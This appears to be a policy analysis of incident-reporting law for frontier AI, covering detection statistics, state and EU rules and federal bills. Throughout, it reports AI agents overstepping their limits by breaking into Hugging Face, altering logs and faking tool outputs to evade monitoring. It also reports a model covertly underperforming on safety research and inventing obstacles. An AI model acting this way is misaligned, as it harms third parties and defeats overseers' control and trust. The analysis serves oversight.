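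Let *n* be the number of agent runs, *r* the chance of a control incident in each run and *d* the detection rate. A run then produces a detected incident with probability *r* × *d*. If the runs are independent and the developer reports everything it detects, the chance of no reports in *n* runs is (1 − *rd*)ⁿ, which for small rates is close to e^(−*nrd*). The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *nrd* must equal about 3, and so:

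upper bound on the incident rate ≈ 3 / (runs × detection rate)

For a developer that reports no incidents in 300,000 runs, the result depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Upper bound on the incident rate | Incidents at that rate in 300,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 300 |

With a detection rate *d* of 10%, the developer could have had 30 control incidents and still had a 5% chance of detecting none. More runs would lower the bound on the incident rate, but the number of incidents that could have gone unnoticed would stay at about 3/*d*.

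The formula also assumes that one run does not affect another. The July agents broke this assumption. After one agent found a way to get files from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours. If agents share a message board, or even just the same flaw in their environment, their incidents cluster.

Clustering makes a clean record less reassuring. If the 300,000 runs took place in 300 batches of 1,000, and the agents in each batch either all overstepped or all behaved, the developer would have only 300 independent observations. Even with perfect detection, zero reports would show only that fewer than about 1% of batches go wrong, and one bad batch would mean 1,000 agents misbehaving at once.

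A system that behaves differently when monitored causes a worse problem, because the formula treats detected incidents as a fair sample of all incidents. If a developer monitors 10% of its runs and its agents overstep only in the other 90%, the developer will report zero incidents whatever the true rate. Increasing the number of runs from 300,000 to 300 million would not help, because the monitored runs contain no information about the unmonitored ones.

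Nobody has shown that the July agents behaved this way. Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and they aimed most of their concealment at the automatic scorer. But they looked for ways to make their records misleading, so a regulator should not assume that monitored and unmonitored runs are alike. A developer can compare the two by choosing at random which runs to monitor, hiding the choice from the agents, and later reviewing the logs of a sample of the unmonitored runs. This comparison works only if the agents cannot alter the logs.

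### Exposure by type of task

The number of runs is a crude measure of exposure because some tasks are far more likely than others to lead to trouble. The test that OpenAI's agents were taking had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

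OpenAI also found that the agents mainly responsible had used extremely high reasoning effort, working on their tasks for much longer than usual. Its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

A developer could therefore report a million safe runs, nearly all of them short and easy, and reveal almost nothing about what its agents do when they get stuck. Exposure data should at least separate runs by length, whether the agent completed the task, and what it had access to. These totals contain no customer data and few trade secrets, so a developer would have little reason to withhold them.

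### A gap that no incident count would show

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on November 4, 2026, describes a problem that would almost never show up in an incident register. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research without disclosing it, abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles.

OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

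No individual result would have revealed this behaviour. The model failed to complete about 90% of items under the safety framing and 84% under the other, so a single failure is only 1.07 times as likely under the safety framing, which is almost no evidence. The model did not need to break into a system or exceed its permissions, so there might be no control incident to report. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

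The gap appears only when someone compares many results. By a standard calculation, a tester needs about 500 independent items under each framing for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual 5% significance level. Items from the same task are not fully independent, so a test that includes several per task needs more. A frontier developer can easily run a test this large, but an outsider without access to the model cannot.

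OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the drop in completion rates, but it found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts and grew during reinforcement learning. A well-behaved model might reasonably decline some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and OpenAI argued that an open refusal would have been the right response to many of them. The misaligned behavior was hiding the lack of effort, because a researcher who gets poor work without a warning may conclude that a safety method has failed when the model did not really try it.

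Matched comparisons would rank higher if they were less narrow. OpenAI found this gap because its staff already suspected something. The same test would not have revealed a model that did worse work for one company's competitors, or one that followed its limits only when its instructions mentioned monitoring. A regulator could ask developers to run a standard set of comparisons on each new model and publish the differences. It would have to keep some of the tasks secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

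### Who gets to read the transcripts

The most revealing data, agent transcripts, are also the hardest to share. If an agent works in a hospital or a law firm, its transcripts contain information about patients or clients who never agreed to let a regulator read it. Transcripts of internal tests can reveal how a developer trains its models. If a transcript records a break-in, it may also contain the victim's private data and enough technical detail for someone else to repeat the attack.

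A summary avoids much of this, but the company writing it decides what to include. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack omitted the exact instructions it had given the agents. Those instructions matter because an event is a control incident only if the agents acted without being told to. OpenAI's statement that the behaviour was unintended may well be right, but readers of its report cannot check it against the instructions.

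Secure access is better. METR's team worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and read raw chains of thought that OpenAI would probably not have published. The investigators said in their opening statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment from OpenAI for the work. Readers therefore got an outside account of the incident while OpenAI kept the transcripts.

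However, the investigation was voluntary, and OpenAI could limit its scope. The investigators looked almost entirely at July 7–13, which left out the early message boards in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. A regulator with a legal right of access could choose its own dates and questions. GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

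Most transcripts would never need to leave the developer. A regulator could require developers to preserve them for a fixed period, send regular counts and summaries, and open the full records to inspectors after a serious incident. On site, inspectors could also read a small random sample chosen by the regulator to check that the summaries are accurate. Inspectors could start with transcripts from internal tests, which exposed some of the worst behaviour in 2026 and should contain few ordinary customers' conversations.

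## Incident duties in state and European frontier AI law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report some incidents. The Californian and European duties already applied in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities. California officials concluded that the break-in fell below their state's reporting threshold.

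### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, or changes or copies them, and this leads to death or injury;
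- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

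The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. Illinois's SB 315 has four similar categories, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for the reports and also treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable.

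| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who reports | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
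| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the deadline and recipients for Illinois. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms the 24-hour rule for Illinois.

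California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so. California's maximum is less than half of what Cruise paid after misdescribing one crash. The EU can fine a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

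The public will see little of what developers file. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Both states can share the reports with other government bodies. EU authorities must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

On California's incident form, a developer gives only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer need not report when it detected the incident, what share of activity it monitors, or how many agent runs there were. The EU code calls for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. It also calls for any related patterns, including near misses, but only once there has been a serious incident to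 report.

### The break-in under California's wording

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. This is easy to confirm for most of the definition.

The categories on loss of control and on model weights don't apply because nobody was hurt. Even if the agents had copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, OpenAI would have had to report it under the weights category only if somebody was injured as a result.

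The catastrophic risk category comes closer to fitting. The agents' conduct meets the definition because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but no reported damage came near $1 billion. It is a stretch to say that a risk of a billion-dollar loss has materialised when the loss was far smaller. However, the law could be read to require only some "harm", even a small one, from a risk that has materialised, and courts must construe SB 53 liberally.

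The strongest argument for a duty to report under SB 53 is that the agents were deceptive. They put false tool outputs in some transcripts, altered some action logs and gained access to credentials for OpenAI's security sensors. The law excludes deceptive behaviour only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and the exclusion applies to no other category of incident. This is narrower than Mission Local's description of SB 53 as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which would exclude the break-in. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack and had not designed the test to see whether they would subvert its monitoring.

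However, the METR investigation found that the agents aimed most of their concealment at the test's automatic scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. If the scorer is not part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring", much of the evidence of deception would not count. The developer would also have to accept that the episode demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the law does not specify how large an increase is material. An attack by about 700 agents on another company seems like good evidence of a material increase, but a lawyer could argue that it only revealed an existing risk.

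Both readings are defensible, and the developer is the first to choose between them. A developer has little reason to file a report if it can defend not filing.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That limit is sensible for ordinary hacks, in which an AI company is the victim, but in this case the company's own agents were the attackers.

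The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 defined incidents more broadly, covering events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives as an example a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which describes the break-in well. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, on March 27, 2026, the governor signed an amendment she had negotiated, which replaced this definition with California's. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the break-in would also have fallen under SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

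Other disclosure laws do not fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) point out in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. Those laws could have required Hugging Face, the victim, to notify people, but OpenAI had no duty to tell California that its agents were responsible.

### Why Europe heard about it

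Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its model to the breach on July 20, so the deadline would have been July 25. The duty applies even if the breach injures no one and causes less than a billion dollars of damage.

OpenAI might still have argued that it owed no report, because the AI Act exempts research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, and an unreleased prototype did most of the hacking. But a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so the exemption might not have covered the whole incident. OpenAI's notification does not settle whether a report was required, since a company may report voluntarily.

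The EU's power to fine developers under these rules began on August 2, 2026, after the break-in, so OpenAI had a duty to report the incident but faced no immediate fine for failing to do so. It had already told Hugging Face, and it made the incident public itself, so it would have gained little by not telling EU regulators.

### Whether a report would have come in time

If California had required a report of the attack, OpenAI would have had until August 4, 15 days after it recognised its agents' role. By then it had already disclosed the attack publicly. An earlier report, about the agents' secret message board, would have been worth more:

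| Event that starts the clock | California's 15 days | New York's 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| June 27: OpenAI staff trace an alert to agents using the board | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 20: OpenAI links its agents to the attack | August 4 | July 23 |

The attack on Hugging Face began around July 10. Even if SB 53 had covered the message board, a report filed on the last permitted day would have arrived after the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. New York's deadline would have given a regulator ten days to ask questions. California therefore needs a shorter deadline as well as a broader definition of a reportable incident. A regulator would also have to read the report promptly and have some power to act on it, which California currently lacks.

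### Duties with almost nothing in return

These laws require developers to report incidents, but developers do not need permission to release a model and do not earn it by reporting. SB 1047 came closer to regulating release. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the bill included prohibitions on deployment and required audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" by comparison.

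The EU has more leverage. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market or order its withdrawal, although developers don't need its approval to release a model. A developer that hides a serious incident therefore risks losing market access as well as being fined.

New York requires something like a permit. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The state office can require more information in it, but the law does not mention a power to refuse or revoke a statement. A company that operates without one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The statement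 would be much closer to California's permits for driverless cars if it included incident and usage data and the state could suspend it.

The clearest relief in the state laws is from duplicate paperwork. California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer that opts in and follows the federal standard counts as complying with the state's incident reporting rules. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a developer that opts in. The October 2026 federal guidance on control incidents would probably not qualify yet, since it creates no duty to report.

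This saves work without relaxing any safety rule, but it could leave California with less information. New York requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time; SB 53 does not. California could accept federal reports in place of state ones without ever receiving them.

### Who checks

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it is "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

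SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law and tell the attorney general. But an engineer who saw the message board in May would have had trouble identifying a violation, because nothing required OpenAI to report the board.

Illinois has gone further than the other two states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the state's law the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier developers. The auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which should include its reporting duties, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit. An auditor who finds an unreported incident in a developer's records could expose it. But audits cannot change the definition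 of a reportable incident, so a developer that left out an event like the break-in could still pass.

An auditor also needs records to examine. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to save a copy of its agents' message board before wiping it.

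### Proposals to widen the duties

GovAI addresses its recommendations on near misses, internal use, independent investigations and data preservation to the EU as well as the US states. EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely tell one another what they learn.

The statutes cover internal use better than they first appear to. SB 53 covers unreleased models, and its form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Most internal incidents are excluded by the requirements for injury or catastrophic risk, so adding the words "including internal use" to a statute would change very little.

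*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act by Gomez and others that found two other gaps: no way to combine related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. If agents with the same flaw carried out 20 separate attacks that each did $60 million of damage, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single incident would reach California's $1 billion threshold.

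GovAI also proposes that regulators pilot a safe harbour to encourage early and candid reports. Developers would still have a duty to report, but they would get protection in exchange for coming forward. Deciding what to protect them from is difficult. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so waiving it would offer little, and a developer may worry more about lawsuits. Protection from lawsuits would weaken the claims of people the developer had harmed.

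The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, defends SB 53's basic design. It argues that acting too early could entrench bad rules, that acting too late could leave people exposed to serious risks, and that a law that generates evidence helps with both problems. Carnegie wants California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and it expects the way incident reports are triaged to shape the system for years. The break-in exposes a weakness in this argument, because it was the year's best-known incident and SB 53 produced no mandatory report of it.

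### What California is doing

Newsom's office responded to criticism by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires an annual review, starting by January 2027, of the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not of a critical safety incident. New York has more flexibility because its office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, so the state might be able to ask for near misses without a new law.

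In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He also ordered them to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that independently verify AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors.

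The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include:

- broader incident reporting;
- baseline safety standards set by the state, with independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- verified plans for shutting a model down, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
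- power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

The shutdown authority would change the most. California's DMV could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road within weeks because the company needed a permit. The power to shut down a model would give the state similar leverage over an AI developer without requiring a permit first. For now these are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide whether to act on them. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

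### Cost and overload

A broader duty would produce more reports, and a small state office could miss the important ones. The volume looks manageable for control incidents. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs. On the pessimistic assumption that a developer conducted 1,000 such runs a year and had incidents at the same rate, it would file 1,900 reports, fewer than the roughly 2,400 crashes a year that companies have been reporting to NHTSA. At the pace NHTSA expects of its analysts, reviewing the 1,900 reports would take about 1,300 hours, less than one person's working year.

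Agent transcripts are longer and harder to read than crash reports, so the true figure could be several times higher. New York can pay for this because its law charges the office's running costs to the large developers. Control near misses would be far more numerous, and full reports on all of them could well overwhelm an office.

Duplication is a better objection. Once all three state laws are in force, a developer may have to report the same incident to four state offices, on two deadlines, and to the EU. A shared form would remove much of this repeated work without narrowing what developers report.

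AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to keep a long list of specific near misses out of a statute, where it would soon be out of date, but it does not justify waiting for an injury before requiring a report. A general definition like the federal one for control incidents should age better than a list.

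### Models that these laws do not reach

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that thresholds based on computing power miss much of the danger. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. A developer below the threshold has no duty to report such an incident, though SB 53 encourages reports about smaller models.

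Open models, whose weights anyone can download, pose a further problem even above the threshold. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, but a developer usually cannot see what its model does on someone else's computer. It may detect almost no incidents, so it could comply fully and report nothing. The business running the model is better placed to notice an incident, but the duty to report falls on the company that trained the model. Members of the public, including victims, can report to California, but the state has to review only reports from frontier developers.

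Matias and Zhang would consider an AI system's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting in which it operates. They also want less burdensome ways to file reports, and they want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including companies that deploy models. This wider coverage would include many more firms, some of them too small to have a safety team. A hospital that gives an agent access to patient records could reasonably be required to report when the agent exceeds its permissions. A hobbyist running the same model on a laptop probably would not file a report even if the law required it. To learn about incidents involving such users, a regulator would have to rely on reports from victims, security firms and the companies that host models and agents.

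## Federal bills that pair incident reporting with relief from state law

Several bills in Congress would replace parts of these state laws with a federal duty to report incidents. Developers would accept this duty and outside audits in exchange for some limits on the states' power to regulate them.

Under these bills, Congress would make the trade once for the whole industry, freeing every developer from the state rules whether or not it reported honestly. Exchanges between a regulator and an individual firm are different. NHTSA, for example, can withdraw Zoox's vehicle exemption if the company breaks its terms. Under the bills, a developer that hid an incident could be fined, but no regulator could reimpose the state rules on it, so once a bill had passed, the arrangement would work much like an ordinary reporting duty.

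### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI.

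In return, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident to a Commerce Department centre within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor licensed by the centre. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the requirements for frontier models closely track the state laws. The reporting duty would therefore have added little to California's existing requirements, and the requirement to hire a licensed auditor would have added more.

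DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the reporting and audit requirements would also have expired after three years. Congress could then have used the incident reports from those years to judge the trade, and developers would have had to ask again for relief from state law.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on July 23, the week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925) uses the same four triggers for a critical safety incident as California's law: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. California's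 law counts stolen weights and loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The bill has no such condition, so the break-in would probably have qualified under it as a loss of control. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it could still switch off.

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. Waiting for lawyers to agree on how to classify those facts would not extend the deadline. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

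The report could contain as little information as the one California requires, although a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could require more by regulation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so filing a report a week late could lead to a penalty of up to $7 million.

The audit requirements depend on a developer's size over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would judge whether its safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a developer in this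 top tier after an incident. This power is close to the compulsory investigations GovAI recommends, but it covers only the largest companies.

### How much state law it would displace

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports to government. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, regulate companies that only deploy AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

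It is unclear whether "new" obligations include those already in force. California could argue that its obligations are not new because its law has been in force since January 2026. But the bill stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing ones.

The ban on state incident reporting is also wider than the federal duty that would replace it. The federal duty covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the ban refers to safety incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. If a small company's model powered a computer worm, no federal rule would require the company to report it, and a state could not introduce a reporting rule aimed at AI developers. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so this gap would grow if companies learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

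The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set up its reporting system but does not delay the ban on state laws. For up to six months, developers might have no duty to report to a state and no federal system to report to.

Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. The ban also does not depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down the disclosure requirements, for example, the states might still be unable to restore their own.

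States would keep some influence. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and sue developers for penalties. California might also be able to create the emergency shutdown power recommended in November, since shutdowns are not among the three barred areas, but a developer could argue that it conflicts with the federal shutdown power. The ban would block the recommended expansion of incident reporting.

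### Deception outside evaluations

The deception trigger targets misalignment more directly than the other three. It would cover an agent that altered security logs to hide a plan to copy itself to outside servers, provided the episode showed a large enough increase in catastrophic risk.

The definition would exclude many other deceptions. An agent that misled only a customer would not count, because the model has to deceive its developer. GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research probably would not count either. The model hid its lack of effort from OpenAI's staff, but it did not have to subvert a control, and the link to a catastrophe is indirect.

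The developer would decide first whether an event met the definition. The Under Secretary must review every report the developer files, but has nothing to review if it files none. At a very large developer, the verification organisation could read the internal records and disagree with the developer's decision. The bill lets the organisation refer violations of the auditing rules to the Attorney General, but does not mention missed incident reports.

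Employees could submit confidential reports as members of the public, but they could lose their jobs for doing so because the FRONTIER Act omits the June draft's protection against retaliation. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticises the lack of a route for whistleblowers to report violations.

Even honest reports of deception would be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer reports 500 cases in one year, retrains its model and reports 100 the next. Two very different changes could explain the fall:

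| | Before retraining | If the model deceives less | If the model hides better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive acts | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share the developer detects | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Reports | 500 | 100 | 100 |

A developer that retrains a model can penalise only the deception it detects, so the model may learn to be honest or learn which deceptions escape punishment. In the second case, incident reports would look better while the deception became harder to find.

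Tests designed to provoke deception could help distinguish the two, because researchers can examine every run and compare what they find with what the ordinary monitor flagged. The bill sensibly excludes deception in these tests from incident reports. A developer that had to notify the government each time a test provoked deception would have a reason to stop testing.

The regulator still needs the results in some form. The Under Secretary sets the minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish, and could require those frameworks to include a detection rate. This would be better than adding the rate to the incident form, which a developer with no incidents would never fill in.

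### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require no audits and would not override state AI safety laws. Developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred.

This reporting duty comes with considerable relief. Nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against it in a lawsuit, a prosecution or an administrative case. Governments also could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to deal with a risk to public safety or national security, or to enforce the reporting duty.

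Like the FAA's protection for pilots, the protection in Moran's bill covers the report and leaves other evidence available, but it lacks the FAA's exclusions for accidents and crimes. If an AI agent emptied a company's bank account and the developer's report explained which monitoring failure allowed it, the company could still sue and demand the agent's logs. The company could not use the report or any analysis the developer wrote solely to prepare it.

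That may be a fair exchange for candour, but the limit on regulation is harder to defend. If reports showed that agents often escaped from a certain kind of test, an agency would want to write a rule about it. The agency would have to rely on the public safety exception, and developers could challenge whether the exception applied.

Moran's bill covers far more behaviour than the FRONTIER Act. A developer would have to report any attempt by a model to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access. If the prescription agent ran on a covered model, its use of the nurse's password would be reportable even if the login failed. The bill also covers near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm, and it requires developers to report the date they discovered the incident, which California's form omits.

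Its exemption for tests is also narrower. Deception in a test would still be reportable if it indicated how the model would behave in deployment, so the regulator would get some of the evidence it needs to tell whether a model is honest or just better at hiding its deception. This would also increase the number of reports, so the Commerce Department would need to accept totals for minor events or set a severity threshold.

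| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Developers covered | Frontier developers | Those above 10²⁶ operations | Those the Commerce Department designates |
| Outside audits | For large developers | For large and very large developers | None |
| State AI laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development | Those in three areas | None |
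| Length of that relief | Three years | No expiry | Not applicable |
| Limits on using reports against the developer | None in the sponsors' summary | None | Broad, with exceptions |

### The argument over the terms

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that one national standard would protect the public and give developers clear rules (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, contrasts the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". Only three states have comparable laws, and those laws share most of their definitions, so state regulation is less fragmented than his phrase suggests. A national standard would still save developers some duplicate work.

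A stronger argument is that the federal government can do things states cannot. Bullock (2026) makes this argument in *Congress Should Do Something*, written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in general terms. The Commerce Department could set a minimum standard. It could also regulate auditors, who might otherwise compete to be the least troublesome because the companies they audit pay them.

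Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but concludes that it would do more harm than good because it displaces too much state law. In deciding whether the draft displaces a particular state law, courts would probably look at the law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from doing. A state law on children's chatbots might be struck down for the same reason if developers could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

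Bullock is more concerned about future state laws. States might pass stronger rules between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become clearer, and the draft would block those rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Bullock, writing about the draft, said it would be reasonable to replace state rules on transparency, audits and incidents with strong federal versions. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that than the draft does, and it expressly protects state laws on children. But it replaces a three-year ban with a permanent one, which makes Bullock's worry about locking in the rules of 2026 more serious. Congress could keep most of the benefit of uniform rules by limiting the ban to developers with a federal duty to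 report and restoring the expiry date.

### Protection from lawsuits instead

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed another trade in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

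This is closer to an exchange than the FRONTIER Act, because a developer gets the relief only if it opts in. Protection from lawsuits may also be worth more to developers than relief from state reporting rules. But people harmed by misuse would find it harder to recover their losses from developers, and the protection would do little to encourage reports of misalignment. When an agent attacks another company without instructions, no customer has misused it, so the developer could still be sued.

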